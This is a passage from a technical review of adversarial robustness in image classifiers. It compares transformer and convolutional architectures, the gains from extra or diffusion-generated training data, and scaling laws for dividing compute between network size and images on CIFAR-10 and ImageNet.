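| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | Epochs | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22.8 million | 5.0 billion | 300 | 72.56% | 48.08% | 50.40% | 26.68% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 million | 4.6 billion | 300 | 72.72% | 49.46% | 48.42% | 24.52% |
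| ViT-M | 39.5 million | 8.4 billion | 50 | 72.40% | 48.80% | 50.56% | 28.12% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50.3 million | 8.8 billion | 50 | 74.10% | 52.42% | 50.88% | 25.64% |
| ViT-B | 87.1 million | 17.9 billion | 250 | 76.30% | 54.66% | 56.30% | 32.06% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.8 million | 16.0 billion | 250 | 75.90% | 56.14% | 49.12% | 23.34% |

At the smallest and largest sizes, ConvNeXt leads by about 1.5 points in robust accuracy, and clean accuracy hardly differs. Each accuracy comes from a single run on 5,000 test images and has a standard error of about 0.7 points. ConvNeXt-S leads ViT-M by more, but it has a quarter more parameters, and both models trained for only 50 epochs, which puts the transformer at a disadvantage.

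ViT-B was more accurate than ConvNeXt-B by 7.2 points under the ℓ2 attack and 8.7 points under the ℓ1 attack. If the attacker's limits are uncertain, these gains matter more than ConvNeXt-B's 1.5-point lead under the ℓ∞ attack. ConvNeXt is the better choice for the standard ℓ∞ test, especially with a short training schedule.

The layout of a network seems to matter at least as much as the choice between attention and convolution. The isotropic ConvNeXt differs from ViT-S mainly in using convolutions instead of attention, so comparing the two gives some idea of what attention contributes. With patch stems, they were about equally robust after 300 epochs (44.2% and 44.0%). With convolutional stems, ViT-S led by 2.2 points. The regular ConvNeXt-T, which reduces its resolution in stages, beat the isotropic version by about four points with either stem, although it is also somewhat larger.

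Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows and reduces resolution in stages, fits this explanation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B for 300 epochs with three attack steps. In Singh and colleagues' table, Swin-B has 56.2% accuracy under AutoAttack and ConvNeXt-B has 55.8%, a negligible difference.

Enlarging the test images can slightly improve both families without retraining. When Singh and colleagues went from 224 to 256 pixels on each side, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.1 points for ViT-B and 1.2 for ConvNeXt-B, even though larger images give an attacker more pixels to change. Clean accuracy also rose.

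### How recipes blur the rankings

Differences between training recipes are often larger than those between families. Singh and colleagues' table includes several versions of the same architectures, each with its original stem and tested with AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Network | Lowest result | Highest result | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 36.6% | 44.0% | 7.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 44.4% | 48.6% | 4.2 |
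| ViT-B | 43.0% | 53.5% | 10.5 |
| Swin-B | 48.1% | 56.2% | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.3% | 55.8% | 1.5 |

The same problem affects newer comparisons. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, selected four strong ImageNet networks to compare their decisions with people's:

| Network | Family | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
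| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | transformer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

ViT-B's 7.5-point robustness lead over ResNet-101 in the first two rows may not be due to architecture. ViT-B has almost twice as many parameters and was trained with a longer schedule, a different optimiser and stronger augmentation. Changing the training recipe alone has moved ViT-B by more than 7.5 points. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are a fairer comparison because they are similar in size and were both trained for 300 epochs with AdamW. Their accuracies come from 1,000 images and have standard errors of about 1.5 points, so Swin-L's lead of 2.2 points is weak evidence for the transformer.

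### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Many users have only a few thousand labelled images. They can adversarially train a pretrained network on their own data, which is called robust fine-tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters on six image datasets, covering subjects such as flowers, cars and satellite views. The researchers paired each network with both plain adversarial training and TRADES (β = 1), which makes 80 configurations. They trained each configuration in three ways: the whole network for 50 epochs, the whole network for 5 epochs, or only the last layer for 50 epochs.

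All training used ten-step ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255. The tests covered clean images, AutoAttack's ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and common corruptions such as noise and blur. In each of the 30 combinations of dataset and test, each of the 80 configurations earned points for the others it beat, and the total points determined the overall ranking.

After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet came first. Two CoAtNet-2 models with different pretraining came second and third. CoAtNet-2 is a hybrid that uses convolutions in its early stages and attention in its later ones. Of the top ten models, six were purely convolutional, two were hybrids and two were transformers. All ten used TRADES.

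Pretraining differed between many of these networks, so comparing those with the same pretraining is more informative. The table gives the average accuracy over all 30 combinations, calculated from the published totals, for networks of 87 to 89 million parameters trained with TRADES:

| Pretraining | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 54.7% | – | 41.7% |
| ImageNet, 22,000 classes | 66.0% | – | 30.7% |
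| 22,000 classes, then 1,000 | 56.7% | 60.2% | 25.9% |
| Web images with captions | 64.7% | – | 42.8% |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet | 55.4% | – | 30.9% |

ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 13 to 35 points, but Swin-B beat ConvNeXt-B in the only table row that includes both. Since Swin-B also uses attention, attention does not by itself explain ViT-B's lower scores.

Gaps this large probably reflect how quickly the networks adapt as well as how robust they can become. The batch size was 1,042 and the flower dataset has only 1,020 training images, so 50 epochs amounted to about 50 weight updates. ViT-B might catch up with longer training, as transformers did on ImageNet. The test was also weaker than standard AutoAttack, because it apparently used only one of the four attacks on each image.

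Networks adversarially pretrained on ImageNet took the top three places with the two methods that need less compute, training for five epochs and training only the last layer. The best average accuracy was only about 26% with the first method and 30% with the second, so they are poor substitutes for full fine-tuning. After 50 epochs, the best adversarially pretrained network came ninth.

Fine-tuning also makes modern architectures usable on CIFAR-10. Singh and colleagues report that they hardly work there otherwise. When fine-tuned from networks already robust on ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T reached 92.7% clean and 56.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, and XCiT-S reached 90.1% and 56.1%. ConvNeXt-B reached 93.6% and 58.2%. Its robust accuracy is slightly higher than the 57.2% of Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16, which has three times as many parameters but was trained on CIFAR-10 alone. For training from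 scratch on CIFAR-10, a residual network is still the safer choice.

For a small dataset, ConvNeXt-B with normal pretraining on a large dataset is a good starting point, and Swin-B is a reasonable alternative. TRADES is worth trying with either.

### Mobile networks

Phones and other small devices need networks with only a few million parameters. Awad and colleagues' collection includes several, trained with a cheap method called free adversarial training, which uses each gradient computation for both the attack and the weight update:

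| Network | Parameters | Clean | PGD-20, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 2.6 million | 56.6% | 27.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | 58.5% | 30.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 64.7% | 34.8% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 5.5 million | 58.8% | 29.8% |
| ViT-Tiny, 16-pixel patches | 5.7 million | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 21.6 million | 68.1% | 39.8% |
| ViT-Small, 16-pixel patches | 22.1 million | 67.8% | 36.0% |
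| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| ViT-Large, 16-pixel patches | 304.3 million | 72.4% | 36.6% |

EfficientNet-B0 has a fifth of ResNet-50's parameters but was more accurate on both clean and attacked images. Among the small networks, the transformer had the lowest accuracy under attack. ViT-Large had the highest clean accuracy in the collection but was less robust than EfficientNetV2-S.

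Awad and colleagues trained their transformers and convolutional networks differently, although they describe the protocols as identical. The transformers had a different optimiser, a thousand times as much weight decay, different image cropping and a fixed 300 epochs, while training of the convolutional networks stopped early based on their loss on clean images. Comparisons within a family are therefore more reliable than those between families. The study also didn't use AutoAttack.

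The ranking was quite different after fine-tuning on small datasets. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, EfficientNet-B0 ranked 78th and 80th of the 80 configurations, and MobileNetV3 ranked 56th and 63rd. The best networks with fewer than ten million parameters were the hybrid CoaT-Tiny in 18th place and EdgeNeXt-Small in 23rd, both with TRADES.

The evidence is weak for the researchers' conclusion that hybrids are the best small networks. They labelled EdgeNeXt as convolutional in some tables and hybrid in others. MobileViT, another hybrid, ranked 74th and 76th, and CoaT-Tiny fell to 62nd with plain adversarial training. EdgeNeXt was less sensitive to the choice of loss and ranked 33rd with plain adversarial training, so it is the safer small network to fine-tune. With a full-sized training set, EfficientNet-B0 is more promising.

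## Adding training data, and how its effect compares with architecture

The best redesigned convolutional networks gained about 3.5 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Training an unchanged network on half a million extra images adds more than twice as much and also raises its clean accuracy. Extra data could also change which network is best, because a design that helps with 50,000 images may help less with a million.

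### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, worked out how many examples a simple problem requires. Each example has a label y, +1 or −1, and d features:

x = yθ + σ · noise

The vector θ is unknown and has length √d, so a typical feature has a mean of about 1 or −1. The noise is standard normal, and σ is a small multiple of d^(1/4), so σ is still much larger than 1 when d is large.

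A single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. With w = yx, the classifier labels each new example x′ by the sign of w·x′. The useful part of this score is θ·θ = d. The random part is around σ²√d, a small fraction of d, so the sign is nearly always right.

The same classifier fails under attack. An attacker who can change every feature by ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values in w. Since w consists mostly of noise, that sum is about 0.8σd, and the attack removes far more than the d that the classifier relies on. Averaging n examples divides the noise in w by √n. The classifier then withstands the attack roughly when

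0.8 · εσ/√n < 1, or n > 0.64 · ε²σ²

Because σ² grows like √d, the number of examples has to grow like ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved this with two bounds, in which c and c′ are constants:

- With n ≥ c · ε²√d examples, the averaging classifier has a robust error of at most 1%, for ε up to 1/4.
- With n ≤ c′ · ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an average robust error of almost one half, which is no better than guessing.

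The second bound holds because a small sample gives little information about θ. The best estimate of θ from such a sample has entries smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from examples of one class and add it to examples of the other. The two classes then cannot be told apart using only the information in the sample.

This limit holds for every architecture, but only on this distribution. In a second data model by Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need about √d examples to be robust, but a network that first replaces each feature with its sign needs only one example, because taking the sign undoes any change smaller than 1.

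On MNIST, a fixed thresholding layer at the start of the network greatly reduced the number of training images needed for a given robust accuracy, as expected, because images of handwritten digits are almost black and white. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Architecture can therefore replace data when it builds in something true about the images, but nobody knows an equally simple rule for colour photographs.

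Ordinary networks also needed more data for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy. When Schmidt and colleagues trained on subsets of SVHN, which has more than 600,000 images of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

### Why the extra images need no labels

Labelling is usually the expensive part of collecting data. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the extra examples in Schmidt's first model can do without it. A few labelled examples give a classifier that is accurate but not robust. That classifier guesses labels for the unlabelled examples, and these guesses are called pseudo-labels. Averaging the pseudo-labelled examples gives

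w = aθ + noise that shrinks as the number of examples grows

where a is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. Wrong labels shorten the useful part of w but leave its direction unchanged, and more examples can make up for the shortening. The number needed grows roughly as 1/a². If 95% of the pseudo-labels are right, a is 0.9 and the learner needs only about a quarter more examples than with perfect labels.

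Irrelevant examples do more harm. If only half of the unlabelled examples are relevant to the problem, the learner needs twice as many relevant examples, and therefore four times as many examples in total.

Carmon and colleagues tested the value of labels on SVHN, which has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra ones. With a perturbation budget of 4/255 and a tuned PGD attack, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% when they had pseudo-labels and 86.4% when they had their true labels. On CIFAR-10, 8,000 labelled images plus 500,000 unlabelled ones gave higher robust accuracy than 50,000 labelled images.

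True labels still matter when the pseudo-labels are inaccurate. *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (2019) kept the amount of unlabelled data fixed and found that both clean and robust accuracy rose with the accuracy of the pseudo-labels. The two results are compatible, because a classifier that already recognises most house numbers produces mostly correct pseudo-labels, so using the true labels instead would change few of them.

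### Preparing and mixing the images

Carmon and colleagues took their extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the large web collection from which CIFAR-10 itself was drawn. Most of its pictures show none of the ten classes, so they had to filter it. Their method, robust self-training, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier normally on the labelled images, only to produce pseudo-labels.
2. Remove every candidate image that is close to a test image.
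3. Score the remaining candidates with a filter. Carmon and colleagues trained one to recognise the ten classes and an eleventh, "none of these".
4. Keep the highest-scoring images of each class, here 50,000, and give them their pseudo-labels.
5. Train a new network adversarially on both sets, with a fixed share of each batch from the original images.

For synthetic data, a generative model trained on the original images supplies the candidates. The labelling, selection and mixing are otherwise much the same.

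The adversarial training in step 5 is essential. When Carmon and colleagues trained a network on the same 550,000 images without it, the network had 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

The share of original images in each batch also needs tuning. Gowal and colleagues varied it for a WRN-28-10 with Carmon's 500,000 images:

| Original : extra images in each batch | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
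| 10 : 0 | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| 9 : 1 | 88.60% | 51.79% |
| 7 : 3 | 90.37% | 56.58% |
| 5 : 5 | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 3 : 7 | 90.99% | 59.36% |
| 1 : 9 | 90.57% | 58.06% |

At the best ratio, 3:7, training still used each original image about four times as often as each extra one. That seems sensible because the original images have correct labels and come from the same source as the test set.

### Gains with the network held fixed

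With an even mix, the 500,000 images raised the robust accuracy of this WRN-28-10 by 7.6 points and its clean accuracy by 6.1. With TRADES, robust accuracy rose by about as much, from 51.9% to 59.5%.

The extra images also roughly halved the drop in clean accuracy caused by adversarial training. A normally trained WRN-28-10 has about 96% clean accuracy with or without the extra images, so the drop shrank from about 11 points to about 5. At least half of the original drop on CIFAR-10 was therefore due to a shortage of images, rather than to an unavoidable trade-off like the one in Tsipras and colleagues' model, which more data could not reduce.

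More images did not always help. Gowal and colleagues repeated the filtering with their own classifier and trained on sets of three sizes, again with an even mix:

| Extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 90.95% | 57.29% |
| 500,000 | 90.68% | 59.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 91.00% | 58.89% |

The difference between the last two rows is within the variation between seeds, so a million images helped no more than 500,000. Each larger set contained the smaller one plus images with lower scores, and Gowal and colleagues concluded that the added images were less relevant. But the mixing ratio may also have limited the largest set, because changing it to 3:7 added 1.3 points with a million images, for a total of about 60.2%. They did not report results at that ratio for their own set of 500,000.

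The choice of images mattered as well as their number. Gowal and colleagues' 500,000 images gave 0.7 points more robustness than Carmon's, although both sets came from the same collection and were selected with nearly identical filters.

Larger datasets also need longer training. Robust accuracy was highest after 200 epochs with only the original images and after 400 with the extra images. Here, an epoch means processing as many images as the CIFAR-10 training set contains. Stopping both runs at 100 epochs would have reduced the apparent benefit of the extra images from 7.6 points to 3.3. Extending training with the extra images to 800 epochs lowered robust accuracy by 1.4 points, so half a million extra images delayed robust overfitting but did not prevent it.

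### Synthetic images

Few datasets have a source of extra images like 80 Million Tiny Images, but a generative model can supply images without one. Diffusion models are the most successful kind for this purpose. They are trained to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image in many small steps.

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), a later paper from Gowal's group, used generators trained only on the original training set. Its best CIFAR-10 network had 66.10% robust accuracy, almost nine points above the previous best without outside images and slightly above the 65.88% that Gowal and colleagues had reported with real extra images. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class, the gain was only 3.3 points, to 33.49%.

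Generated images improve robustness even though the generator was trained only on images that the classifier already has. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proposed that generated samples fill the space between the original images more densely than cropping or flipping can. Adversarial training then has more points around which to keep predictions stable. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* found that even unrealistic images, drawn at random from a normal distribution, improved robustness somewhat, so part of the benefit does not depend on realism.

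Augmentation can provide some of the same benefit. Carmon and colleagues had found essentially no gain from two popular augmentation schemes, but *Fixing Data Augmentation* obtained a gain by combining augmentation with weight averaging. According to Huang and colleagues, a recipe of this kind brought a WRN-70-16 to 60.07% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra or generated images, compared with 57.20% in Gowal and colleagues' earlier work.

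*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) replaced the generator with a newer diffusion model. A WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million of that model's images reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. The architecture's accuracy has risen from 57% to almost 71%, mostly because of data, although the training recipes also changed.

Generator quality is usually measured by FID, the distance between synthetic and real images. In one experiment, *Better Diffusion Models* generated five million images and kept one million for training. Better generator settings lowered FID from 4.03 to 2.98 without taking longer. Clean accuracy rose from 87.82% to 88.09%, and robust accuracy from 61.29% to 61.46%. Both changes are in the expected direction but small enough to be due to the random seed. Larger differences in FID would be needed to show how much quality matters at a fixed number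 of images.

### Does extra data shrink the lead of a better architecture?

RobustResNet-A1, the deep and narrow network with a redesigned block, can be compared with the standard WRN-28-10 under three conditions. The two need about the same number of FLOPs:

| Recipe and data | RobustResNet-A1 | WRN-28-10 | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recipe, CIFAR-10 only | 54.42% | 51.66% | 2.8 |
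| Longer recipe, CIFAR-10 only | 59.39% | 57.50% | 1.9 |
| Longer recipe, 500,000 extra images | 63.70% | 62.80% | 0.9 |

The lead fell from 2.8 to 0.9 points, so the added data may have provided part of the gain that had come from the architecture. The redesigned WRN-70-16 of Peng and colleagues seems to show the same trend. In their own comparison, apparently with diffusion-generated images, it led the standard WRN-70-16 by 1.3 points (66.33% against 65.02%). With 50 million synthetic images, it led by only 0.4 points (71.07% against 70.69%). The standard network was 5.7 points less robust in the first comparison than in the second, so it was probably trained on far fewer synthetic images in the first.

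These figures do not show that adding data caused the decline. Half of the fall in RobustResNet's lead happened between the first two rows, where the training recipe changed but the data stayed the same. Even without extra data, the improvement of Peng and colleagues' design over a WRN-28-10 ranged from 0.3 to 3.5 points, depending on the training loss.

For the second and third rows, Huang and colleagues trained RobustResNet themselves but took the WRN results from other papers. They list four published results for a WRN-28-10 trained with 500,000 extra images, ranging from 59.53% to 62.80%. Differences in training recipe alone therefore changed the baseline by 3.3 points, more than any lead in the table.

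The two networks in the third row may have been trained on different extra images. Huang and colleagues used Carmon's set, while the WRN-28-10 result comes from Gowal and colleagues, who apparently used their own. On a WRN-70-16, their own set gave a result 0.8 points higher than Carmon's. If the difference were the same here, RobustResNet would lead by about 1.7 points when both networks used the same images, almost as much as without extra data.

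Gowal and colleagues provide a better test of network size, because they trained twelve WRNs with the same recipe, both with and without Carmon's images. Averaging their results by width and by depth gives:

| Networks | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width factor 10 (four depths) | 51.47% | 58.95% | 7.5 |
| Width factor 20 (four depths) | 52.78% | 60.73% | 7.9 |
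| 28 layers (three widths) | 51.46% | 59.37% | 7.9 |
| 46 layers (three widths) | 52.67% | 60.37% | 7.7 |

All twelve networks gained between 7.3 and 8.5 points from the extra images. The advantage of doubling the width grew from 1.3 to 1.8 points, and that of going from 28 to 46 layers fell from 1.2 to 1.0. Changes this small could be due to chance. Extra data did not remove the benefit of size in this experiment, but the smallest network with extra images was 5 points more robust than the largest without them.

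For a project on CIFAR-sized images, training data is therefore the first thing to improve. A better architecture is still worth having afterwards, since neither set of results shows its advantage disappearing with more data.

### An experiment that would settle it

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of factors, would train both WRN-28-10 and RobustResNet-A1 on each of three training sets: CIFAR-10 alone, CIFAR-10 with 500,000 real images, and CIFAR-10 with several million synthetic images. Running each combination with both the basic and the longer recipe would separate the effect of the data from that of the recipe.

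The quantity of interest is the interaction, or the change in the lead of network A over network B when data are added:

I = (A with data − B with data) − (A without − B without)

A negative value of I would mean that adding data shrinks the lead. If robust accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and each network is trained once, I has a standard error of 0.23 × √4, or 0.46 points. Only changes of more than about 0.9 points would then be detectable. RobustResNet's lead fell by 1.0 point between the last two rows of its table, which is barely above that threshold even before allowing for the differences in recipe and images. With five seeds per combination, changes of about 0.4 points would be detectable.

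Each network would need its own weight decay, mixing ratio and number of epochs for each training set, because Gowal and colleagues found that the best training length changes with the amount of data. The whole design takes 60 final runs. Gowal and colleagues took one and a half to two hours to train a WRN-28-10 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 cores, so the final runs would take roughly 110 hours on that hardware if RobustResNet trains as fast.

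### Whether data and low curvature do the same job

A design that works by preventing overfitting would plausibly lose some of its lead as training data is added, since more data also prevents overfitting. Low-curvature activation functions are the obvious candidates for this effect, because they narrow the robust generalization gap.

The two remedies work differently, however. In Singla and colleagues' experiments, SiLU narrowed the gap but, with early stopping, was no more robust than ReLU. Gowal and colleagues also stopped both of their runs early, but extra data still raised robust test accuracy by 7.6 points. Extra data must therefore do more than suppress overfitting late in training, and they also provide information about where the boundaries between classes should go.

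If low curvature substitutes for data, adding data should help gently bending functions less than sharply bending ones. Gowal and colleagues' comparison of activation functions only partly fits this prediction. When they added the extra images, Softplus lost 0.4 points relative to ReLU, while SiLU gained 0.5 and the more sharply bending GELU gained 1.1. But ELU, which bends more sharply still, lost 0.3, and ReLU, which has the sharpest bend of all, benefited less than SiLU and GELU. Only GELU's change is clearly larger than the variation expected between single runs.

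Dai and colleagues' results with six million synthetic images are also inconsistent. On a ResNet-18, Swish with a learned, steeper bend beat SiLU by 2.2 points without the synthetic data and by 1.1 points with it, which fits the substitution idea. On a WRN-28-10, however, adding the data widened the lead from 3.5 to 5.3 points.

Weight averaging behaves more like a substitute for data. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, its best setting added 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 alone but only 0.7 with extra images. Testing whether curvature works the same way would require training Swish at several steepnesses and dataset sizes, and recording robust accuracy on the training images too. If the best steepness rose with the amount of data, low curvature would partly be compensating for scarce data.

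### Networks trained on billions of images

Some recent evidence seems to contradict the idea that data has a large effect. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image classifiers, each trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a network misclassifies after they are altered.

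In separate fits, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a success rate 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower. But the larger networks also tended to be trained on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to 0.5 points, while that of size fell only to 12.5. By this estimate, going from a million images to a billion would lower the success rate by only 1.4 points.

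In Gowal and colleagues' adversarial training, by contrast, adding data improved robust accuracy more than enlarging the model did. Training on eleven times as many images raised it by 7.6 points, while using about seven times as many parameters raised it by 2.4.

The studies measured robustness to different kinds of attack. Zimmerli and colleagues' attacks changed colours, overlaid geometric patterns, inserted other objects, or used blurred, noisy and artistic versions of images. Unlike AutoAttack's changes, these are often plainly visible and have no size limit, and the attacks do not use the network's gradients to find its weak points.

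None of the 36 networks was adversarially trained either. They would probably have almost no accuracy under AutoAttack, however much data they were trained on, just as Carmon's normally trained network had none after training on 550,000 images. The study therefore describes how accurately normally trained classifiers label unusual images.

Even for that question, the fitted effects are hard to interpret, because the networks also differed in architecture, training objective and data quality. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images without labels, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%. Two networks trained on about 155 times as much data had slightly higher rates. Zimmerli and colleagues concluded that careful selection can matter more than volume, which is consistent with what Gowal and colleagues found when they filtered a much smaller collection for adversarial training.

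## Dividing a compute budget between network size and data

Training compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of images processed, so with a fixed budget, a larger network must learn from fewer images. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs of different sizes, estimate the best way to divide the budget and how much accuracy a larger one would add.

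### A scaling law with little data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WRNs on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of these choices:

- four sizes, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16;
- ReLU or GELU;
- the plain loss or TRADES;
- 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 attack steps;
- 100 epochs, or 400 epochs with weight averaging;
- CIFAR-10 alone, or with one million synthetic images.

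They then fitted a set of small decision trees to 70% of the runs, which closely predicted the AutoAttack accuracy of the other runs from their settings. Synthetic data, the loss and the number of parameters were the most useful settings for prediction, ahead of the activation function. This ranking depends on the options they tried, since a wider range of network sizes would have made size look more important. The loss and weight averaging made a large difference to robust accuracy in runs without synthetic images, while network size mattered more in runs that used them.

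To measure the effect of compute, Debenedetti and colleagues divided their runs into 19 ranges of training FLOPs and kept the most robust network in each. The fitted curve was

accuracy = C · FLOPs^0.01

so ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023. That turns 60% into about 61.4%. The exponent is rounded, and values between 0.005 and 0.015 would give anything from 60.7% to 62.1%. Electricity use, by contrast, rose almost in proportion to compute.

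The low exponent applies to training with little data. No network had more than one million synthetic images, so extra compute could only go to larger networks, more attack steps or more passes over the same images. The runs also fell short of earlier work. A WRN-70-16 trained with the settings of *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reached 59.92% under AutoAttack, against a published 63.58%, and careful checks of the code did not explain the difference. That gap is more than twice the gain the curve predicts from ten times the compute.

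### Adding terms for data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues used up to 100 million synthetic images to fit their law, and they included image quality, measured by FID. With N parameters and D training images, their formula for the loss is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to the limited number of images. The third is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. Worse images (a higher FID) raise the third term and shrink the second, so adding more of them soon stops helping.

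The fitting went as follows:

1. Generate seven sets of synthetic images, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54, using three generative models and different numbers of generation steps.
2. Train eight WRNs with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million of these images, using TRADES and ten attack steps. With few exceptions, each run used an image only once.
3. Measure the TRADES loss on the CIFAR-10 test set under PGD-40.
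4. Fit the terms for size and number of images to the runs with the best generator, then fit the two FID exponents to runs on three other sets.
5. Check the formula on sets that played no part in the fit.

The formula predicted the losses on two held-out sets well but fitted the worst set (FID 35.54) poorly. Bartoldson and colleagues also left out networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because the smallest networks had higher losses than the formula predicted. Including those runs changed the constants only slightly.

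Training takes about 7,822 · N · D FLOPs, compared with 6 · N · D for a language model. The constant is larger partly because a ten-step adversarial update takes nine times as much compute as a standard update. A WRN also applies each filter at many positions in the image, so one forward pass needs about 290 operations per parameter instead of two.

### The best division

With a fixed compute budget, making the network 1% larger means using 1% fewer images. This lowers the first term of the formula by 0.24% and raises the second by 0.23%. The loss is lowest where these changes cancel out, which happens when the two terms are almost equal. To keep them almost equal as the budget grows, N has to increase as compute to the power 0.48 and D as compute to the power 0.52. With ten times the compute, the network should therefore have about 3 times as many parameters and train on about 3.3 times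 as many images.

With the rounded constants and an FID of 1.65, the formula gives roughly these divisions:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Images | Nearest WRN in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 20 million | 60 million | WRN-82-4 |
| 10²⁰ | 65 million | 200 million | WRN-82-8 |
| 10²¹ | 200 million | 640 million | WRN-82-12 |

The first two rows lie in the region that Bartoldson and colleagues left out of the fit, so the smallest network might do better with somewhat fewer images and more parameters.

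The exponents also depend on the method. When Bartoldson and colleagues took the best run at each level of compute, N grew as compute to the power 0.56 and D as compute to the power 0.43 for one of the good generators. For the worst generator, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, so more of any extra compute should go to the network when the synthetic images are poor. A third method, which accounted for networks overfitting to flawed images, gave nearly the same exponents as the formula for perfect images.

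A network half the optimal size can reach the same loss by training on more images, which takes only about 10% more training compute. It then needs less compute to classify each image, so a network smaller than the formula recommends is sensible when it will be used heavily.

### Results from the law

All three methods agreed that the most robust earlier network, the WRN-70-16 of *Better Diffusion Models*, was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same compute on a much smaller network, and then trained a larger one with a bigger budget:

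| Network | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, earlier work | 267 million | – | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8, same compute | 79 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16, more compute | 366 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

WRN-82-8 gained 0.9 points over WRN-70-16 with less than a third of the parameters. These are single runs, but the gain is larger than the usual variation between seeds. The better division of compute may not account for all of it. Bartoldson and colleagues used several image generators, some with a slightly lower FID than the others. WRN-82-8 is also deeper and narrower than WRN-70-16, close to the proportions that did best in the studies of depth and width. Training a wider network with 79 million parameters on the same images would separate the effect of shape from that of size.

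The largest run processed 500 million synthetic images, 300 million of them unique, along with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. Real images were not essential during training, since another network trained only on synthetic images reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy, although the image generators had learned from CIFAR-10.

To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line:

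accuracy = 125.75% − 74.96% · L

For the largest run, the formula gives a loss of about 0.70 and the line an accuracy of about 73.6%, close to the measured 73.71%. The prediction is for PGD-40, which usually gives a result about one point higher than AutoAttack, so the network did slightly better than predicted. The formula also allows an estimate of how much accuracy each limitation cost this network:

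| Source of loss | Loss | Cost in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | 0.06 | 4.4 points |
| Number of images | 0.07 | 5.6 points |
| Image quality | 0.08 | 6.2 points |
| Floor with perfect images | 0.48 | 10.2 points |

Ten times the compute, divided optimally, would shrink the first two losses by about a quarter and add roughly 2.4 points. This is more than the 1.4 points in Debenedetti and colleagues' law, as expected when the amount of data can grow with the network.

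Every network in the study was a WRN with SiLU, so the law cannot be used to compare architectures. A design that only used its parameters more efficiently could recover at most the 4.4 points lost to limited size in the largest run. A design that learned more from each image, or that lowered the floor, could gain more. Fitting the same formula to a second family, such as the RobustResNets, would show which constants depend on the architecture.

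### The predicted ceiling near 90%

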